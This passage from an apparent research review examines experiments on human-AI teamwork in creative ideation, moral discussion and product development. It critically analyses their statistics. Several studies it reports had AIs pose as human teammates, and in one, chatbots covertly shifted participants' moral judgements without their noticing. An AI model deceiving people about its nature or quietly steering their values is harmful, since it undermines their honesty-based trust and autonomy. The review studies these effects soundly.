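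### Passing work between people and AIs

The best laboratory evidence for synergy comes from a word game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word, such as "compass", and learned how close in meaning each guess was. In each of ten rounds, a player made ten guesses, and the best one went to the next player as a hint. The players were all people, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a random mixture of the two.

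Mixed groups had the highest average top score per round, 87.8, and AI-only groups had the lowest, 65.3. The AI played better in mixed groups because people gave it hints from parts of the vocabulary it would not have tried, but the people did no better than those in human-only groups. On its own, the AI kept guessing words close to the previous hint, and only 37% of its guesses in a game were different words, compared with 58% in mixed games. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score to 72.8, so some of the benefit comes from combining different kinds of player, whether or not any of them are human.

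Human-only groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' main advantage was speed. The game also differs from most creative work, such as designing a toy, because it has a hidden target and gives exact feedback after every guess.

Without such feedback, mixing people and AIs can work much less well. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o repeatedly chose and rewrote one another's short stories. On average, readers rated the AI-only stories 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, the human-only stories 2.48 and the mixed ones 2.33. The mixed networks therefore showed neither synergy nor augmentation in these ratings, but they ended up with the most varied stories. The AI-only stories became more alike over time.

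### Better ideas that are more alike

Loss of diversity is easy to miss because each idea may improve. Suppose a town asks five teams how its library could attract more visitors, and judges rate each idea out of 10. Every score could rise even if the teams' ideas became more alike.

| Team | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Homework club (5) | Reading contest with prizes (7) |
| B | Tool lending (6) | Reading contest for families (7) |
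| C | Evening concerts (4) | Reading contest on an app (8) |
| D | Seed exchange (6) | Reading contest between schools (7) |
| E | Repair workshop (5) | Reading contest for commuters (7) |

AI raises the average from 5.2 to 7.2, and every team does better, but the town now has five versions of one idea, a reading contest. If each of the original ideas had a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If each reading contest has a 60% chance of working, but they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 60%.

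Variety also matters if a company wants only its best idea. As *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains, the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. For example, if people's ideas average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, an AI's average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and both follow a bell curve, the best of 20 human ideas will score about 78 on average and the best of 20 AI ideas about 75. The AI can make up for this by producing 100 ideas, the best of which would score about 80, but only if the extra ideas don't just reword the first 20.

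Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an early experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

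In a later reanalysis of other experiments, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a more extreme case among toys that people had invented using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. Penn Today reports that all the ideas from the human-only group were unique. *ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025) reports that nine people using ChatGPT came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5, but they were still far less varied than people's.

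These participants worked alone, so the results do not show that groups with an AI teammate lose as much variety. Discussion might lead different groups to different ideas. Kamada and colleagues compared ideas across groups and found no significant change in similarity when the AI was available. But they had only four groups per topic in each condition, and they left out the AI's own suggestions, which are the ideas most likely to recur across groups.

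### Keeping ideas varied

In an article from Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke and Terwiesch advise varying the prompts, using several models and starting with human ideas. Varying prompts is easy, but it may not be enough. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models still clustered together. A team using five models may therefore get much less than five times the variety it would get from one.

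Another approach is to give the AI different personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this by having ten personas write 300 story plots and offering writers some of the plots. With only about 32 stories per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of diversity. In the comparison of AI and human teams, GPT-4.1 agents with different personas produced less novel but more useful ideas than agents without personas, and were no more creative overall.

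Having people come up with their own ideas before using AI looks more promising. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that AI reduced collective diversity when it supplied the ideas but not when it refined ideas that people already had. This makes sense because the variety comes from people's different starting points, and polishing a metaphor needn't change what it is about. Many of Govers and colleagues' participants worked this way by choice. Others may need a rule or an incentive, because a writer who lets the AI choose the topic may get a better story for less work and is little affected by the lost variety.

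### How the choice of measure changes the result

Whether AI appears to improve creative work can depend on the criterion used, even within a single experiment. In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, Lin (2026) had 32 design students work on the same brief with and without AI. Experts rated the AI-assisted work higher for how it framed the problem and how the design would work, but they rated the human-only work higher for innovation and for its proposed solutions.

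People's ratings of their own ideas are even less reliable. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), 20 participants rated their ideas as better and more novel after working with a set of AI colleagues than after working with a simpler system (5.95 compared with 4.97). The participants knew which system they had used, and they may have mistaken an enjoyable session for a productive one.

Independent judges avoid that bias, but they often disagree. In La Scala and colleagues' study, the two human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.45. Averaging two such scores gives a reliability of about 0.62, meaning that about 62% of the variation in the average reflects something the raters agree on and the rest is noise. Noise makes standardised effects look smaller, so a true effect of 0.5 would appear as about 0.39. Small brainstorming experiments that find no difference in quality may therefore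 be missing a real one.

Computed measures are consistent, but they can give high scores for the wrong reasons. Shiiku and colleagues measured variety by comparing the words in different stories, all derived from one about a man called John whose cat had his key. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o often dropped them and wrote about dreams and the cosmos. The human stories therefore scored as more alike partly because people had followed the instruction to elaborate on the story they were given.

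Other measures convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning and calculate how far apart the texts are. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) warns that paraphrasing alone can raise even these diversity scores, though the ideas stay the same. In that experiment, which put people at different stages of a chain of AI writers, human stories were rated lower than AI stories but were far less alike. An editor who needs one good story might reasonably prefer the AI's, but human stories would be more useful for filling a whole anthology.

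## Laboratory experiments on moral discussion

To test whether an AI improves a moral discussion, researchers first have to define a better discussion. They can look at the reasons people give, the viewpoints they consider, whether they reach agreement, whether the process treats everyone fairly, and whether anyone changes their choice. AI teammates seem to affect how groups talk more than what their members decide, though the evidence on decisions is thin. Chatbots instructed to change one person's moral judgement have had much clearer effects.

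### Standards that conflict

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute over how the United States allocated donated kidneys. The system took account of patients' waiting time and the years of life they could expect to gain, and critics asked whether that was unfair to older people.

Suppose three people discuss a rule for allocating kidneys. Two want each kidney to go to whoever would gain the most years of life, and the third thinks this wrongs older patients. An AI that steers them towards a compromise may produce agreement, but the third person might go along with it without getting an answer to the objection. An AI that keeps raising the older patients' case will bring out more viewpoints and may leave the group divided. One of the first two people might change sides, which would be an improvement if that person had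 overlooked something, but not if the others had worn them down.

Two of the scales in the three-task experiment conflicted in this way. Raters gave a discussion the top mark for progress only if the group reached a clear, well-reasoned consensus. But they gave an individual's answer the top mark for perspective-taking if it weighed several viewpoints, whether or not the writer agreed with anyone else. A group whose members understood one another perfectly but still disagreed would therefore lose marks only for progress.

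### A self-driving-car dilemma with an AI in the group

The most detailed study of an AI teammate in a moral discussion is *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, by Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025). They treat awareness of different moral viewpoints as the goal, rather than agreement. Their 217 participants, described as university students, faced the same dilemma as in the three-task experiment: swerve and kill the passenger, stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or choose at random. As in that experiment, participants answered alone before and after a ten-minute group chat.

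The study had 31 groups of three people, 29 groups of two people and a supportive AI, and 33 groups of two people and a contrarian AI. The AIs ran on GPT-5 and posed as people.

Two trained coders sorted the 2,850 messages by the kind of claim each one made, if any. A grounded claim comes with a reason, and a qualified claim comes with a condition or limit. These examples are invented:

| Type of claim | Example |
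|---|---|
| Simple | "The car should swerve." |
| Grounded | "The car should swerve, because one death is better than ten." |
| Qualified | "The car should swerve, unless the passenger is a child." |
| Grounded and qualified | "The car should usually swerve, because that saves more people, but not if they ran into the road on purpose." |

A speaker's score is the share of their claims that have a reason, a condition or both. Someone who makes five claims and gives a reason for four of them scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the reason, so "The car should swerve because pedestrians are nicer people" counts as much as the grounded example in the table.

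| | Three people | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a reason or condition | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| Words about care and harm | 7.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Topic drift (higher means more drift) | 6.48 | 4.16 | 4.72 |
| Estimated chance of changing one's choice | 17% | 21% | 30% |

### What changed in the discussions

In groups with a supportive AI, the share of claims with a reason or condition was about 10 percentage points higher than in human-only groups (95% interval 1 to 18), or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.028, but correcting for just the two comparisons with human-only groups would raise it to 0.056, so the result is only suggestive. It is also unclear whether the "speakers" in this analysis include the AIs, which would matter a good deal if GPT-5 gave reasons more often than people did.

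A contrarian AI made almost no difference to this score (0.4 points), although research on dissent in human groups suggested that disagreement would draw out more reasons. Participants already supported about three quarters of their claims without an AI, which left limited room for improvement.

Jin and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the contrarian AI modestly broadened the range of moral concerns discussed. They measured this range by counting words that a specialised dictionary links to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The significant result is that participants with a contrarian AI used more care words relative to authority words than participants in human-only groups. Care was already by far the most common concern, and its share of words rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the difference came from authority words, which fell from about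 1.6% to 1.3%. If anything, the discussion narrowed, because participants talked slightly more about the most common concern and less about one of the rarer ones.

Word counts are also a crude measure of viewpoints. About 71% of participants' messages contained no moral words, but people can make a moral point without them, as in "ten families would lose someone."

The effect on topic drift was clearer. The researchers divided each chat into overlapping stretches of five messages, labelled each stretch with its main moral concern, and compared the sequence of concerns in the first half of the chat with that in the second. A group that talked about care throughout would score close to zero, while one that began with care and ended with loyalty and authority would score higher. Drift was 36% lower with a supportive AI and 27% lower with a contrarian one, and both differences stayed significant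 after correction.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that lower drift could mean the AI kept people on the subject or kept them from exploring. The measure also covers the whole transcript, so an AI that kept repeating the same concern would lower the score even if the people wandered as much as before. The distance between two sequences also tends to grow with their length, and the researchers don't describe adjusting for this.

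They also mapped which moral concerns appeared close to which kinds of claim. Groups with a supportive AI more often linked care and fairness to claims that had both a reason and a condition. These groups were widely separated from human-only groups on the map's main axis. If one group of each type were picked at random, the supportive-AI group would fall on the same side of the human-only group about 85% of the time. But the method sets that axis to separate the groups as much as possible, so the figure exaggerates how different the discussions were. Contrarian-AI groups did not differ significantly from human-only groups.

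### What people wrote and chose afterwards

The AIs had little visible effect on the justifications that people wrote alone after the discussion. Justifications scored higher on a computed index if they drew on several moral concerns and connected concerns that were further apart in meaning. The estimated effect on this index was 0.11 for a supportive AI (rough 95% interval −0.14 to 0.35) and 0.19 for a contrarian one (−0.05 to 0.42).

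These estimates exclude any benefit that came through better-supported claims in the chat, because the statistical model holds such claims constant. That benefit would be small, at about 0.05 on the index. A supportive AI was associated with a share of supported claims 0.4 standard deviations higher, and people whose share was one standard deviation higher scored 0.135 higher.

The index may be part of the problem. People's scores before the discussion did not predict their scores on the same question after it, a few minutes later. A measure of how someone reasons about a dilemma should be more stable than that. The index correlated fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample of the answers (0.68), so it does measure something, but perhaps mostly what a person happened to write that time.

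About a fifth of participants, 42 of 205, changed their choice. Their first choice was the best predictor of whether they changed. People who first chose to save the pedestrians rarely changed, while those who first chose the random option changed far more often than anyone else. None of the differences between group types was significant.

The discussions therefore changed more than the decisions did, but the AI may still have affected decisions. The odds of changing one's choice were 2.2 times as high with a contrarian AI as in a human-only group, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.0, which is consistent with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. The measure is also coarse, because a person who went from barely favouring the pedestrians to being certain would count as unchanged.

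The analysis also doesn't account for which option each AI argued for, so it can't test the prediction that verdicts follow the majority when the AI is counted as a group member. To test it, researchers would have to record the AI's position and check whether people moved towards it.

### Overlap with the three-task experiment

These participants seem to be largely the same people who discussed the dilemma in the three-task experiment. The two papers share several authors and use the same dilemma, the same instructions for the AIs and the same pilot test, in which 15 people rated how human the AIs seemed at an average of 5.43 out of 7. Jin and colleagues had 93 people in human-only groups, 58 with a supportive AI and 66 with a contrarian one, while the three-task experiment had 93, 61 and 61.

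The strongest evidence is how often participants recognised the AI. Yan and colleagues' regression results for the three-task experiment imply a recognition rate for each kind of group, which can be compared with the rates in the separate papers on the dilemma and the film plots.

| AIs correctly identified | Three-task experiment | Separate paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, supportive AI | 28.7% | 28.8% |
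| Dilemma, contrarian AI | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Film plot, supportive AI | 25.4% | 25.5% |
| Film plot, contrarian AI | 31.4% | 31.6% |

Two unrelated samples of about 60 people would typically differ by around six percentage points on a measure like this, even if the true rates were identical, so four near-perfect matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The ethics approval number also matches the one in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which enrolled 905 people, the same number analysed in the three-task experiment.

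However, Jin and colleagues describe their participants as students aged 18 to 27, whereas only 61 of the 905 people in the three-task experiment gave "student" as their employment status, and only 16% were under 25. The description may be wrong. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration*, the paper on the film plots, also calls its participants university students, and the researchers told participants that their teammates were "students". Only the participant records could settle the matter.

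Until the researchers clarify this, the two papers should count as one experiment, not as independent evidence that a supportive AI improves moral discussion. Together, they also make the benefit look smaller. One supportive AI may have led to better-supported claims during the chat, but in the three-task paper it barely raised raters' scores for people's individual reasoning afterwards.

### An AI that looks for common ground

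An AI can try to find a position that everyone accepts instead of joining the argument. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built it, summarise how it works and what they found.

Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as in an election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

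Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority, just over 56%, preferred the AI's version. The AI produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the team found similar results in a representative sample of the British public. But comparing groups before and after can't separate the effect of the AI's statements from the effect of thinking about the question for a quarter of an hour.

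The experiment measured agreement and, to some extent, fairness. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more weight than that. Whether that is a fault depends on what fairness requires. Suppose two members rate statement X 6 out of 7 and the third rates it 1, while all three rate statement Y 4. X has the higher total (13 compared with 12) and would win a vote by two to one, but Y would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. The developers had tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version, so what counts as common ground depends partly on their choice of rule.

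Agreement is also a disputed goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. In the kidney example, a statement that all three people could sign might leave out the question of older patients because they disagreed about it. They would then have agreed on a text without dealing with the moral problem.

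Later work has not settled whether such a mediator improves people's reasoning. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues discusses how to extend the system to large populations, but its evidence comes from the original experiment. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so faster mediation doesn't save them much effort. As its subtitle indicates, it explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Doing so might reach more people, but someone who sends a representative misses the chance to hear an objection and reconsider.

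### AI advice and individual moral judgements

Experiments with one person and one chatbot show more clearly that AI can change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them, four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot without that instruction. The first chatbot shifted judgements in the intended direction, making some stricter and others more lenient, while the control chatbot produced no change.

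The effects were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations right after the conversations and between 1.0 and 2.1 two weeks later. The sample was small, and comparing people with themselves can give larger standardised effects than comparing separate groups, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from group experiments. But the effects grew over the two weeks, which makes it less likely that people were only being polite to the chatbot. They did not notice that it was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Their views on how severely to punish the behaviour did not change.

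*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two further experiments that randomly assigned participants to language models with different moral outlooks. It concludes that the models influenced people's moral inclinations. The researchers registered their designs and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They did not examine whether some kinds of people are easier to influence.

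Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested an AI that acted more like a contrarian teammate. They asked 130 people about sacrificing one person to save several from a runaway trolley, in one version by flipping a switch and in the other by pushing the person off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against each participant's answer. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted how much people's judgements changed, so familiarity with chatbots may offer little protection against their arguments.

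Jin and colleagues' results are not good evidence that an AI has less influence in a group, although it might, because other members can object to what it says. Jin and colleagues did not instruct their AIs to persuade people to choose a particular option, and a choice among three options can hide shifts in opinion that a rating would show.

### Reflection or undue influence

Suppose Mira thinks it is wrong to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and changes her mind after talking to a chatbot. Her new answer doesn't show why she changed her mind. The chatbot may have helped her as a thoughtful friend might, by making her think seriously about the five for the first time. Or she may have been glad to let something else decide, or heard only one side, argued fluently.

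The evidence so far partly supports the less flattering reading. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five moved people's judgements even when ChatGPT gave no argument, so at least some of the effect doesn't depend on the AI's reasons. But advice without an argument could prompt people to look for reasons of their own. The experiment in which people overlooked the chatbot's persuasive purpose is also ambiguous, because people can learn from someone who is trying to persuade them, even when they don't notice the attempt.

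The shifts lasted two weeks, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot gave people good arguments or manipulated them, because both can have lasting effects. Its ability to push people in either direction doesn't settle the question either, since most moral dilemmas have respectable arguments on both sides.

A more informative experiment would vary the quality of the argument. Some participants would get a strong argument for an option, some a weak one of the same length and tone, and some only the recommendation. If people are reflecting, the strong argument should move them much more than the other two. Half the participants in each condition should get a recommendation for the opposite option, so that the researchers don't mistake a popular conclusion for a good argument.

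Researchers could then test how people use their new view. If Mira now believes that numbers matter most, she should be able to apply this to a new case, such as a shortage of medicine, or explain why that case is different. She should also be able to state the best argument against her position. If she can only repeat the chatbot's conclusion, she has probably deferred to it. The researchers could also tell her what instructions the chatbot had and show her the strongest reply to its argument. If she still holds her view after that, it is more plausibly her own.

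Some of the disagreement would remain even with all of these data. If an AI posing as a person changes someone's mind with an excellent argument, some people could think that only the argument matters, and others that the person had a right to know it came from an AI.

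## Field experiments with product developers and advertisements

Participants in laboratory experiments usually work on invented problems and have little reason to care what happens to their answers. Two large field experiments come closer to ordinary work. In one, Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas for their own business units. In the other, online workers made advertisements that later ran on the social network X. AI improved the proposals of employees who worked alone and raised the number of ads per worker. Whether AI improves the work of people who already have a human partner is much less certain.

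### A day of product development

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, describes one-day online workshops that ran between May and July 2024. The 791 participants worked in commercial roles or research and development (R&D) in units that sell baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D employee, who worked together over Microsoft Teams.

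People in the AI conditions used a chat tool based on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop. They first had an hour of training in writing prompts, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the AI and the training. The training may not have mattered much, because only 38% of people used the suggested prompts, and they did no better than the rest.

Everyone listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Participants could expect their business unit's leaders to see the best proposals. Experts in business and technology rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI. Four of the paper's eleven authors work for Procter & Gamble, so the blind ratings are an important safeguard.

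| | Proposals | Average quality | In the top tenth | Time taken | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 9 (5.8%) | baseline | 381 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 12 (7.7%) | −16.4% | 886 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 11 (9.6%) | similar | 412 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 19 (15.1%) | −12.7% | 925 |

The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average score of people who worked alone without AI. A gain of 0.37 corresponds to a score about 10% higher. Ratings for novelty and impact followed a similar pattern, but the groups did not differ significantly in how feasible their proposals were.

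Length probably doesn't explain why the experts rated proposals written with AI higher, even though these were more than twice as long. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings. People with AI also had better ideas before they had written a full proposal.

The journal article doesn't report how long people took. The times in the table come from the researchers' earlier analysis of the 776 participants who completed all the surveys. They measure elapsed time, so they understate the cost of paying a pair. If one person without AI took 60 minutes, one person with AI would take about 50. A pair with AI would take about 52, or 105 minutes of paid work in total.

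### What a human partner still adds

The best-known result is that one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. This comparison can help a manager decide whether an AI could take a colleague's place. But the two groups differ in both AI access and number of people, so the comparison doesn't isolate what a human partner still adds once everyone has AI. That requires comparing pairs with AI to individuals with AI.

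The table gives five comparisons of average quality between the four groups. The intervals are rough ones, calculated from the published standard errors.

| What changes | Difference in quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person gets AI | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| A pair gets AI | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| A person without AI gets a partner | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| A person with AI gets a partner | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
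| An AI takes the partner's place | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.35 |

Adding a partner barely changed the average quality of work by people who already had AI, but the interval includes a benefit nearly as large as the one partners brought without AI. The apparent drop in the partner's benefit, from 0.24 without AI to 0.02 with it, could be due to chance, because the interval for the change, about −0.55 to 0.10, includes zero.

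The comparison between individuals and pairs is also slightly less reliable than the comparison between people with and without AI, because people who worked alone had about 12 years' experience at the company on average, versus about 10 for people in pairs. When the researchers controlled for experience and other characteristics, the estimated effect of adding a partner to a person with AI rose from 0.02 to 0.09, which could still easily be due to chance.

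The row in which a pair gets AI is the most relevant to whether AI improves a group. The estimated gain is 0.15, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). The experiment gives good evidence that AI helps individuals with this work, but only weak evidence that it helps people already working together.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* estimates why AI helped individuals by comparing their gain in quality, 0.37, with the gain for pairs, 0.15. On this comparison, about 40% of the individual gain may come from help that any worker could use, and the other 60% from the AI doing what a partner would have done. The article calls this split indicative, but even that may be too strong. The gain for pairs could be zero or as large as the gain for individuals, so the data are consistent with almost any split.

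### The best proposals

A company that will develop only a few ideas cares more about its best proposals than about the average. Pairs with AI had 15.1% of their proposals in the top tenth, compared with 7.7% for individuals with AI. The difference is 7.3 percentage points, with a rough interval from zero to 15 (p = 0.061).

That result is suggestive at best. If pairs with AI had matched the rate for individuals with AI, they would have had about 10 proposals in the top tenth instead of 19, so the result depends on nine proposals. The researchers had also registered average quality and the mixing of commercial and technical ideas in advance as their main questions, and became interested in exceptional proposals later.

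Even if the difference is real, it may not come from collaboration. As with brainstorming groups, the fair comparison is with the same number of people working separately. If each person with AI has a 7.7% chance of writing a top proposal, the chance that at least one of two such people writes one is 1 − 0.923², or 15%, the same as for a pair with AI. The company could have got as many top proposals by having the two work separately, although someone would have had to read twice as many proposals to find them.

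### Mixing technical and commercial ideas

Companies combine people from different departments partly because each group tends to think of its own kind of solution. If sales of a razor are falling, an engineer might suggest a new coating for the blades and a marketer might suggest a subscription. The experts in the experiment rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D employees tended to propose technical solutions and commercial employees commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

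The move towards the middle changed what people proposed, but it doesn't explain why their proposals were better, because quality ratings did not depend significantly on how technical a proposal was.

The evidence on pairs is weaker. Proposals from pairs without AI seemed to form two clusters, one technical and one commercial, while those from pairs with AI formed one. The researchers think the more influential member may have dominated each unaided pair, and that AI made contributions more equal. But the clustering is slight. Unaided pairs scored 0.564 on the measure they used, while a flat distribution, with no clusters, would score about 0.556. The researchers also inferred dominance from the finished proposals rather than from who talked or whose suggestions won. Elsewhere, the article describes unaided pairs as producing balanced solutions, which is hard to reconcile with two clusters.

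*The Cybernetic Teammate* also argues that AI makes up for a lack of experience in product development. It reports that employees who didn't regularly do this work performed relatively poorly when working alone without AI. The article's figures don't support this, since those employees' average quality was −0.009, compared with 0.010 for employees who did the work regularly. AI raised quality by a similar amount for both groups, 0.32 and 0.43.

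Experience seems to have mattered more in pairs. Without AI, pairs with at least one member who regularly developed products did 0.31 better than a similar person working alone, while pairs without such a member did only 0.02 better. If this pattern is real, two newcomers to a task gain little from working together, and an AI might help a newcomer more than another newcomer would. However, the estimate for inexperienced pairs is very imprecise, and chance could explain the difference.

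### Mood and confidence

Before and after the task, participants rated how enthusiastic, energetic and excited they felt, and how anxious, frustrated and distressed. The table shows how much these feelings changed compared with people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
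| Two people with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

AI improved people's mood at least as much as a human partner did. However, the participants had signed up for the workshop to learn about generative AI. Some of those who worked without it may have been disappointed, which would make the AI groups look happier by comparison. The researchers told people only that they would get a personalised version of the workshop, but someone who came to learn about AI would probably have noticed it was missing.

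The questions were also about each person's own mood, so they don't show whether partners trusted each other or felt safe to disagree. A pair can have a pleasant day because nobody challenges a weak idea. The researchers similarly note that some friction can help creative work.

Although people with AI were in a better mood and wrote better proposals, they were about 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. Perhaps they felt the work was less their own, or assumed that others had the same help.

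### Having ideas and choosing among them

Everyone listed five ideas before choosing one to develop, so the researchers could measure the quality of the ideas separately from the quality of the choice. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, and the gap between the best and the worst stayed about the same. But people with AI were worse at choosing, with about 37% developing their best idea, compared with about 50% of the unaided pairs. Choosing at random would have given 20%.

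To see why AI still did better, suppose an unaided pair has ideas worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, and AI adds one point to each.

| | Chance of choosing the best idea | Average value of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 5.75 |
| With AI | 37% | 6.4 |
| With AI, choosing as well as unaided pairs | 50% | 6.75 |

In this example, poorer choices would cancel about a third of the benefit of having better ideas, assuming that a pair that misses its best idea picks one of the other four at random.

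The researchers suggest that the AI may have flattered people's early ideas, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully develop themselves. They did not test either explanation. The 13-point gap is also uncertain, with an interval from about zero to 25 points when only pairs are compared.

The experiment did not test an AI as the judge, and some participants may not have asked it for help choosing, so the finding does not establish that AI should generate ideas and people should choose among them, though it is sometimes read that way. A better test would give lists of ideas written with AI to new people, some choosing with an AI and some without, and would also have an AI choose alone. If the new people chose well without AI, a company could use AI to get better ideas while avoiding the poorer choices.

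### Making advertisements with an AI

Ju and Aral tested an AI that worked much more like a group member. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific and randomly paired each with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair made ads for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, choose images and generate new ones with DALL-E 3. Participants earned $9, and two won a $100 bonus for the best ads.

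The AI had instructions to pretend to be human, but 94% of the 1,010 people who worked with an AI and answered the final survey thought their partner was an AI. This makes the experiment more like an ordinary workplace than Yan and colleagues' study, where participants were barely better than chance at telling AIs from people.

The results on productivity changed noticeably between versions of the paper.

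| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,310 | 2,234 |
| Human pairs | 576 | 493 |
| Human-AI pairs | 1,258 | 1,258 |
| Ads | 11,138 | 11,024 |
| Ads per worker, compared with human pairs | +73% | +50% |
| Ads per team, compared with human pairs | −7% (not significant) | −24% |

The earlier version concluded that a human-AI pair could nearly substitute for two people. In the latest version, a human-AI pair clearly produces fewer ads than a human pair, although output per worker is still much higher.

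The latest figures seem more reliable. The earlier version counted 1,052 people in 576 human pairs, 100 too few, so some pairs were probably missing a member, which would have lowered their average output. The latest version is only ten people short. Its averages also add up to the stated total of 11,024 ads, whereas the earlier averages fall more than 700 short of their total.

### Better text and worse images

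About 1,200 other people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads by human-AI pairs scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. The lower score for images may not apply to current models, which are much better at producing and judging images than 2024 models were.

Part of the advantage in text may come from ads that were more complete. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and participants working with an AI were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely than those in human pairs to fill in each of the headline, the main text and the description. Filling in more of the ad is useful to a client, but it is different from writing better sentences. Comparing only complete ads would show how much of the 0.32 advantage remains.

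Ju and Aral also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the ads. It too rated the human-AI pairs' text as better, but it did not rate their images as worse, and it rated their ads as slightly more likely to attract clicks. A company that used such a model to choose its ads would have overestimated how much the AI helped.

Human-AI pairs also produced less varied ads, as in laboratory studies of creative work. Within these pairs, people who left more of the writing to the AI had better-rated text, but their ads were less varied and they submitted slightly fewer of them.

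### What the public did

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X for 20 days in January and February 2025, choosing one or two from each team. People saw the ads 4.9 million times and clicked about 7,500 times, or about once every 650 views. They measured the click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click), the cost of each click, and how long people spent reading the report after clicking.

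| | Human-AI ads compared with human ads | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | −1% | −6% to +4% |
| Reading time | +1% | −8% to +10% |
| Cost per click | +$0.10 | −$0.31 to +$0.52 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For clicks, the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large advantage for either kind of team.

Text quality seemed to matter a little. Ads with better text had higher click-through rates, and Ju and Aral estimate that the AI's improvement to the text raised the rate by about 1% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.2%), or about 11 extra clicks for a campaign that would have attracted 1,000. They also estimate that better text lengthened reading time by about 2%, but that link is statistically significant only when every ad has equal weight, not when every visit to the report does.

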